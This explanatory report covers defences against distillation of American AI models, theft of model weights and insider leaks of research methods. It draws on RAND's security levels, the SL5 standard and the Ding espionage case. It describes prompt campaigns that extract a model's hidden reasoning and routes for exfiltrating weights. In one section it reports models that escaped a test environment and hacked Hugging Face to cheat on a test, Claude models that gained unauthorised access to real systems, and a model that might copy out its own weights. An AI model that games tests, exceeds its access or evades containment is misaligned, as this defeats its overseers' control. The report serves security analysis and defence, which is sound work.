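Some details of the advisory also look wrong. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before at least eight of the twelve existed. Later updates to V3 and R1 could explain some of these entries, but one of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. For Moonshot, the agencies list GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. The main accusation also rests on the developers' own reports,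 so these errors do not refute it, but they are a reason to treat the advisory's account of individual models with caution.

The companies have said little in reply. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed covered the story, and Z.ai did not immediately answer Reuters in October. DeepSeek has written in a paper that it used external data to improve R1, according to House testimony by Mahmood, but external data need not come from an American model. The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers.

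### How much a copying company gains

The best test would be to train a model such as Moonshot's Kimi twice, once with Claude's answers and once without. Only Moonshot could do that, so outsiders have to rely on small experiments and indirect evidence.

Experiments suggest that distillation helps most as a starting point for reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning did better than models trained by either method alone. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, so the size of the gain may not carry over. If the pattern holds for larger models, a copying company still needs chips and skilled researchers after it has collected the answers.

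The amount of data also suggests that distillation plays a supporting role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 words, the total would be 151 billion words, about 3% of a 5-trillion-word training set. That 3% could matter a lot, because developers use such material late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. But Alibaba would have had to get the other 97% elsewhere and do the earlier training without these exchanges. Toner concludes that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that it would be a mistake to assume they merely steal.

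There is good evidence of independent Chinese research. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in 2024, and the study of distillation defences used it in its experiments. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so this use may have been permitted, but a company would be unlikely to choose Kimi's answers if Kimi were only a poor copy.

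Chinese models' progress over time does not match the reported volume of distillation either. SCSP measures performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only about 3 in January 2025. The lead was back up to about 9 points in November 2025, and a later comparison put Claude Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by five points. Chinese developers therefore did most of their catching up before the largest reported campaigns. The lead might have grown further without those campaigns, and companies may have missed earlier ones. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not establish causation.

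The strongest argument for a large effect is China's shortage of chips. Just Security cites estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, although China has 14% of the world's high-end AI computing power and the United States has 74%. It also cites the Brookings Institution's view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers stay this close with fewer chips. Claude runs on Anthropic's chips, so its answers give a Chinese developer training data that it would otherwise need its own chips or human experts to produce. The available evidence supports calling distillation a useful shortcut, especially for programming and reasoning, but not the agencies' claim that it is the core of Chinese AI.

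### Checking accounts and detecting patterns

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer has to hide its identity to get access. Anthropic can ask customers it finds suspicious to prove who they are, and ban those who fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types of account that impostors had exploited most.

Banning individual accounts achieves little on its own because new ones soon replace them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and remove the whole group together. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the company sometimes does this within two hours of the start of a campaign.

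To find such groups, Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests. A single request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for cheap subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. Some legitimate businesses also send repetitive requests, so each of these checks risks blocking paying customers.

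### Hiding reasoning and altering answers

Companies can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which Anthropic encrypts. Distillers responded by looking for prompts that would make Claude reveal the full reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 variations of such prompts, found a few that worked and used those in a larger campaign.

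OpenAI has tested its safeguards internally with automated attackers that adapt to them. Attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. Even at 0.2%, about 2,000 of a million attempts would succeed if nobody intervened, so OpenAI still needs to notice and stop repeated attempts.

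The three agencies recommend a more aggressive measure, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they make worse training data. Researchers have shown that this can work. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) had a model reason normally and then rewrite its reasoning, and student models trained on the rewritten text did worse. Telling the model to write bad training material barely worked, with students scoring within 3% of those trained on normal reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) got a similar effect by changing only the style of the text, and paraphrasing the answers with an older language model did not remove the effect.

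These defences may not last against a determined company. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that researchers have often tested defences against attackers who never change their methods, and that attackers who adapted later broke them. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* found that further training, which a large Chinese developer would do anyway, can undo much of the damage to a student model.

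Altered answers could also harm an innocent customer who never learns why the service got worse. Anthropic chose a more open approach for its Fable model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes the company's promise that a weaker model will answer requests flagged as distillation and that users will be told. Telling users makes mistaken flags easier to correct, but it also lets distillers know that Anthropic has noticed them.

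### Sharing warnings between companies

A distiller that one company blocks can go to another. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, which it considered less protected. All developers therefore have to protect their older models as well as their newest.

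Shared warnings can help with this. Anthropic gives other developers, cloud companies and the authorities technical details that identify suspicious accounts. The agencies want such exchanges to include services that resell access to several companies' models. Toner favours this kind of measure because it also helps against hackers and fraudsters. She warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could divert resources from threats that are at least as serious.

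### The reported fall of up to 99%

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that Anthropic had cut distillation attacks by up to 99%. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), which cites "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by "around 90 to 99%". The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the underlying measure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The 99% figure is therefore the optimistic end of a wide range.

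The measure covers reasoning taken from Claude, not attempted attacks, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can still train on ordinary answers. KultureGeek notes that the company measured the fall on its own platform, so distillers may not have given up and may have moved to other providers.

Even a real fall of this size would leave a lot of data. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A 90% cut from that peak would leave about 300,000 a day, twice what Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek's whole campaign in February, while a 99% cut would leave about 30,000. The difference is large in practice, and Anthropic has not yet narrowed the range.

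The defences also have drawbacks. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Since September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer whose request is wrongly blocked may still have to pay for it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has also turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, losing the revenue from it.

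### Buying other people's conversations

A developer can avoid most of these defences by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude or ChatGPT. Many customers reach these models through another company's app or a proxy service, which sees every question and answer and can save them. Anthropic says that some of these intermediaries sell the records without their users' knowledge, and that SenseTime bought some. It also alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company to collect such records.

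The American developer has almost nothing to detect. The questions come from many real people with different problems, so they lack the repetition that exposes a distillation campaign. The buyer never contacts the developer, and banning an account does not delete conversations already saved. Real conversations may also be better training material than invented prompts, because they show what customers want and how they react to mistakes.

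Hiding the reasoning still helps, since an intermediary can save only what the model shows. Developers could prohibit app makers and resellers from selling conversations and cut off those that do, but they would first have to detect the sales. Watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in a model's wording, might show that a rival had trained on its text, but only after the training had happened. Privacy law may offer another remedy, because people have often not agreed to the sale of their conversations.

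### Contracts, espionage law and the Entity List

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its answers to build competing models. A Chinese developer that does so breaks a contract, but distillation is not in itself a crime. OpenAI could sue, but it would have to prove who was behind accounts opened under false names and then collect damages from a company that may have few assets in the United States. A company that buys conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms at all. Copyright is little help, because American law does not protect text without a human author.

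The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so answers sold to the public probably don't qualify. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, so the technical defences may also strengthen the legal case. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, but the question is unsettled. Prosecutors would have a simpler case against anyone who opened accounts with stolen credit cards or login details, because that is fraud. However, the defendant might then be a proxy operator rather than the developer that used the data.

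Another proposal is to put companies that distil American models on the Entity List. A listing restricts access to controlled goods, software and technology, but does not clearly stop a listed company from querying a chatbot. Zhipu has been listed since January 2025, yet Anthropic accuses it of a large distillation campaign in 2026. The threat of listing would be more serious for Xiaomi, which uses American processors in many of its phones, or for Alibaba, which has a large business outside AI. It might deter them, but the government would need stronger public evidence than one competitor's records. China has already threatened to retaliate.

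### Whether American companies can object

Critics call these complaints hypocritical because American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than 7 million pirated books, and music publishers are suing it for $3 billion. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies, but none had replied by publication.

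They could argue that the two kinds of copying have different purposes. Anthropic has argued in copyright disputes that training on books is fair use because it is transformative and does not prevent the sale of the originals. A distilled model, by contrast, does the same job as its teacher and competes for the same customers. But many authors and publishers say that AI models compete with them too. Chinese developers also pay for many of the answers they collect, though often through fraudulent accounts, whereas writers whose books were pirated received nothing until they sued.

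The objection weakens the companies' claim to have been wronged and may make courts and the public less sympathetic, but it matters less to the security argument. If a copied model can help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse to assist, the danger is the same however the original developer got its training data. The Tribune reports that a US government testing centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable model for hacking among those whose weights anyone can download. That assessment does not show how much of the skill came from American models, but once the weights are public, neither Zhipu nor the American developers can withdraw the model.

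## Theft of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the original and can skip the training, whereas distillation gives a rival an imitation that it still has to train on its own chips.

### What a stolen file is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that much of a model's value is in its weights because a rival would need the same computing power, data and research that the developer put into training to reproduce them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting file is measured in terabytes and would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

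To use the stolen weights, a thief still needs the model's architecture and chips to run it on. The architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers and connections, takes up far less space than the weights. Many employees know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a model at less than $5 per million tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or over 11 trillion words.

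The developer also cannot check accounts, filter requests or cut off dangerous users when someone runs a stolen copy, and further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

A thief's supply of chips limits how widely it can use a stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. But hacking or weapons research needs far less computing capacity than a public chatbot. Export controls on chips therefore reduce the value of stolen weights to China but do not eliminate it, and each chip that reaches China makes stolen weights more useful.

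### RAND's scales of attack and defence

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. From these interviews and published cases it compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's systems
- misusing the login details of people who have access
- breaking the system that controls access
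- going around that system, for example through a less protected copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no outside connection
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- bribing, coercing or planting people

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack methods against real organisations, though not necessarily to steal AI models. Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, a company may guard its main copy of the weights perfectly and still lose them through a forgotten second copy.

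RAND defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and five security levels (SL). Each level is meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Attacker | Who belongs to it | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
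| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 |

The experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

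SL3 and SL5 require very different ways of working. At SL3, employees use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. The company watches for insider threats and keeps two independent layers of security, but it can still run a normal internet business.

The rules at SL5 resemble the handling of state secrets more than ordinary corporate security. Weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection. Hardware as well as software blocks most communication, and someone supervises every person who enters. The company has eight independent layers of security. If a critical system fails, staff leave it down rather than plug in an outside device to repair it.

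RAND assigned measures to levels by expert judgement, not by attacking systems built to each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but meeting the SL4 list does not prove that a company would withstand an OC4 attack.

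### Limiting how much data can leave

The size of the file gives defenders an advantage that they lack with a password or a research idea:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

An attacker with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy out a terabyte of model weights in about 2.2 hours. If the data centre's hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, which gives security staff months to notice the intrusion. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that such a limit holds however the attacker got in.

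A theft could take less than 100 days. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days. Each limit also covers only one exit, so if ten data centres hold the same model, each with its own 10-gigabyte allowance, an attacker inside all ten needs 10 days. The limit doesn't stop a person from carrying out a storage device, or protect secrets that fit in a short message, such as the architecture or a training technique.

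Serving legitimate customers also requires sending data out. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day, so a 10-gigabyte cap would throttle a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly harm it. *Haiku to Opus* proposes compressing the model's ordinary text, which compresses much more than weights do, so that a provider can serve the same number of customers under a lower cap.

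An attacker who controls a server might also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server repeat the model's calculations with the same random choices and flag answers that the model was unlikely to have given. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for theft, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The models they tested are small by current standards, but Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports a prototype of this kind of check, built mainly to detect tampering with the model, on the systems that serve its customers.

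### What companies promise and what outsiders can verify

Public estimates of the leading companies' security come from informed outsiders, not from audits. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group working towards SL5, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might have parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company met SL3. Both estimates are more than a year old, and neither author had published supporting evidence.

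The companies' own security targets in 2025 were modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for comparable models. Actual security may be stronger or weaker than these written commitments, so they do not show how well either company defends its weights today.

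In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it calls ASL-3. It separately recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

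ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page assessment, describes what the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop. They cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can stop those attackers. The company lists ten measures, among them limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and a ban on running unapproved software. It attaches caveats to six of the ten but has removed them from the public version.

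Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) also omits security details, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders have to take the company's word. An independent reviewer with access to the full documents and the systems could check the measures without publishing them. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, and these would be stronger evidence if the reviewers tested the defences instead of only reading about them.

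### Known leaks and unauthorised access

RAND identifies one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked and could not be taken back, citing press reports about Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither case was a theft by a foreign state from a closely guarded data centre, and no American developer has publicly confirmed such a theft.

The most serious recent case at Anthropic involved unauthorised use of a model rather than theft of its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. According to ai.rud.is, they could reach models including the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, closed the route the same day and says that nobody took weights or customer data. The quick response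 is reassuring, but the earlier delay in detection shows that a company can overlook unauthorised use of one of its most sensitive models.

The lack of confirmed state thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intruders behind such attacks also stay hidden for years.

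### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into requirements that a company could build to. The preliminary draft, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, physical protection, personnel and supply chains. It supplements the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, so organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what is new.

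The SL5 Task Force's draft describes an attacker with about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

The design puts the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a larger network with no outside connections. Only tested and digitally signed code runs in an enclave, and hardware caps how much data can leave. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs researchers need, so the standard suggests discarding unneeded text, such as the model's written-out reasoning, before the output leaves.

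Much of this has to be in place years before a company needs it, because the security features of the rooms are hard to add to a finished data centre. The rooms must meet an adapted version of the construction rules for US intelligence facilities. They have continuous barriers in the walls, floor and ceiling, normally no windows, double-door entrances that admit only authorised people, and shielding to keep equipment from leaking radio signals.

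Chips also take years to design. SL5 needs processors that keep the weights encrypted until they reach the chip and block even the host computer from reading them. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of these protections, and that commercial products are not designed to resist physical attacks. Developers would have to tell chipmakers what they need while the chips are still being designed.

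The standard would slow research considerably. Scientists often write a few lines of code, run them on a model and revise them immediately, but the draft bans such interactive work inside an enclave. Training one model across several sites would be even harder, because each enclave must stay in one building and the sites could not exchange large files over a network. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte update would take 100 days to send, so staff would have to carry encrypted drives between buildings. According to the draft, this may make training across sites impossible.

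In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity its staff would lose on such networks, and it planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into the matching physical security. These steps suggest that isolation is more practical than the company first thought, but it has not published the measured productivity loss.

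The case for accepting such drawbacks is strongest for a model that a company uses only internally. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research, at which point most of a model's value would come from that research rather than from customers. A public chatbot must answer people over the internet, and Thiergart left open in a 2025 talk whether a company could serve customers at SL5.

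### Attackers with AI models

RAND bases its classes on the assumption that the most difficult attacks need large teams and years of preparation. AI models that are good at hacking weaken this assumption. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) concludes from cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed operations and individuals. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that, among people misusing AI for hacking, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year. The company assigns these ratings itself and sees only the misuse it detects, so the increase matters more than the exact figures.

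Incidents during safety tests are more direct evidence of what the models can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* describes models that found a previously unknown software flaw, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, models acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

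Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is one of RAND's attack vectors, and it used to require rare skill. A criminal group that can use a model for this work may match a state in some digital attacks. It still can't easily place an agent in a company, tamper with chips during manufacture or listen to a building's electronic emissions. AI therefore moves criminals closer to OC4 in the first few of RAND's categories, and much less in the physical and human ones. A company that has planned only for today's criminals could find its defences too weak even if no state targets it.

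Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Nevo expects defenders to be slower than attackers, because a company has to evaluate and approve a new tool before using it on critical systems, while an attacker can try it at once. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become comparatively more attractive as customer checks improve and defences against distillation get stronger.

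An AI model may become a threat to its own weights by trying to copy itself out of the data centre. The SL5 standard treats such a model as a kind of insider. Many defences against state attackers would also help against this threat, particularly the cap on outgoing data, which applies regardless of who is sending it.

### The export control that BIS removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the weights of advanced models (under 4E091) only if their developers had not published them. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the threshold for an advanced model as more than 10²⁶ training operations, about what 3,200 H100s could perform in a year at full theoretical speed. Sending such weights abroad would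 have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused.

The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091 and, as Holland & Knight note, the related rule that extended American jurisdiction to certain weights produced abroad. The deletion has little direct effect on theft, since an intruder would not have applied for a licence. It matters more for legal transfers, because a developer no longer faces the prospect of needing this licence to copy closed weights to a data centre in another country, and each extra copy gives attackers another target.

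The laws against computer intrusion and trade-secret theft still apply, and trade-secret law fits weights much better than it fits a chatbot's answers because developers keep weights confidential. But prosecutors can rarely arrest a foreign state's hackers, and a conviction would not bring back a file that others had already copied.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, but does not require any particular security level. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal, would class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Reporting a theft would help other companies and the government respond, but only if the developer detected it.

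### Whether a company can defend itself alone

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Those agencies know how other states attack, and they have experience in vetting staff and shielding equipment, which private companies mostly lack. Thiergart also thinks SL5 requires industry and government to work together.

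Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm if a hostile state steals or sabotages its model, and that a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. He wants the NSA and other government agencies to lead regular test attacks on important AI systems. He also wants the government to build small secure sites that can run models before it attempts full-scale ones. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars and belong to the government.

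Anthropic has used a similar argument to justify changing its commitments. Its earlier policy required it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind without making the world safer.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replies that a company should at least try to do what it says everyone must do. If Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, anything less is not enough by its own account. This objection is persuasive for SL4, the level Anthropic recommends. Thiergart says only SL5 needs coordination across industry and government, so the technical argument about top states does not excuse a company from reaching SL4. The fear of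 losing ground to competitors applies to SL4 too, but a law requiring the same level from every leading developer would remove most of that fear.

A defence can also be worth having even if a top state could eventually defeat it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a theft takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the attacker has all of it. Even the most capable states carry out only a handful of OC5 operations, so a developer that can stop everything below that level forces an attacker to use one of them. Most leading developers could not do this when Thiergart and others assessed them in 2025, and in August 2026 Anthropic still counted states among the attackers its protections were not designed to stop.

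## Leaks of research methods through staff

A developer that keeps its model weights secure can still lose the methods it used to make them, because its researchers know those methods and take them along when they change jobs. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's earlier work on weights to this problem. They divide algorithmic insights into three groups, and one example from each shows how short an insight can be:

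- **Training:** for a fixed amount of computing power, a smaller model trained on more text can beat a larger one trained on less.
- **Post-training:** people compare a model's answers, and further training favours the kind they prefer. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).
- **Running the model:** a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model write every word.

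All three are public now, but each was once new. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year that gives:

annual gain = 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

A developer whose methods are a year ahead needs only about a third as many chips to get the same result, so stolen methods could partly make up for the chips that export controls keep from China.

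### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A daily cap on outgoing data protects weights because the file is so large, but a cap of 10 gigabytes would still let out more than 3 million pages of plain text a day. A company can also keep weights on a few servers, while its research methods are spread across code, laptops, chat messages, slides and researchers' memories.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise. But experts told the researchers that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

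Stolen weights immediately give anyone with the chips to run them a working model, but that model soon goes out of date. A stolen method can improve several generations of models. If a rival had learned about RLHF before it was published, it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would still have needed chips, data and skilled engineers. Methods are therefore most useful to an established developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, and much less useful to a criminal group, which would probably have to sell them.

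### RAND's panel of experts

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people in more depth. The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights. Six are new:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in apparently innocent conversation
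- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

The experts worried most about attacks through people, which also include bribery, blackmail, seduction and planting a spy as a job candidate. They rated these attacks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

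Some leaks need little effort from the attacker, because a researcher may describe a method at a conference dinner without realising that it is secret. This may explain that rating, which seems surprising for amateurs. RAND defines them as having at most $1,000 and several days to spend on an operation, so they could hardly train a spy and get him hired. RAND also cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered ordinary office information, so it doesn't measure how often AI methods leak.

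### The gap score and its limits

To decide how strict each security level should be, RAND asked the experts yes-or-no questions about whether attackers could use each route and whether defences could counter it. It converted the combined answers to a five-point scale and compared them:

gap score = attackers' capability − strength of the defences

A large positive gap suggested that a draft security level was too weak, and a negative gap suggested that it was stricter than necessary. RAND then adjusted the levels.

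Twenty people are too few for precise scores. If 16 of 20 experts call an attack feasible, the share among all such experts could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if RAND had picked the 20 at random, which it did not. A score built from yes-or-no answers also measures agreement more than ease, because everyone may agree that an attack is possible and still think it difficult. Readers cannot check individual ratings, because the study refers them to an appendix that does not contain the scores.

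Eight panel members specialised in security engineering or leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore well qualified to judge attacks, but less qualified to judge how much a defence would slow research. The finding about human routes is believable as a broad ranking, but small differences between scores mean little.

### Five levels of secrecy

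RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to its five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. In RAND's hypothetical example, one team at a company has a secret recipe for cheaper training, and a researcher on another team needs to know how the recipe depends on the choice of data.

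| Level | How the company divides knowledge | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | It does not | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Managers share research only with teams that need it | A summary, after her manager asks for it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names, secrecy agreements and monitoring | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a logged channel |
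| ISL4 | Each compartment has its own encryption keys | A traceable copy of that summary, after two people approve it |
| ISL5 | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary on a storage device, which two people hand over |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and about the need to divide up knowledge. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered these essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. They also argued over measures that slow research. Neither side denied the slowdown or the threat, so the dispute was mainly about whether a particular company's secrets justify such measures.

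### The Google engineer

The best-documented insider theft from an AI developer took place at Google. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

Ding copied confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The 2025 indictment alleged that he copied more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors put the number at more than 500 at the trial. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They were therefore mostly about building the computers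 that train models, and only partly about what RAND calls algorithmic insights.

During the same period, Ding was discussing a senior job with one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used his staff badge to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, 22 months after the first upload.

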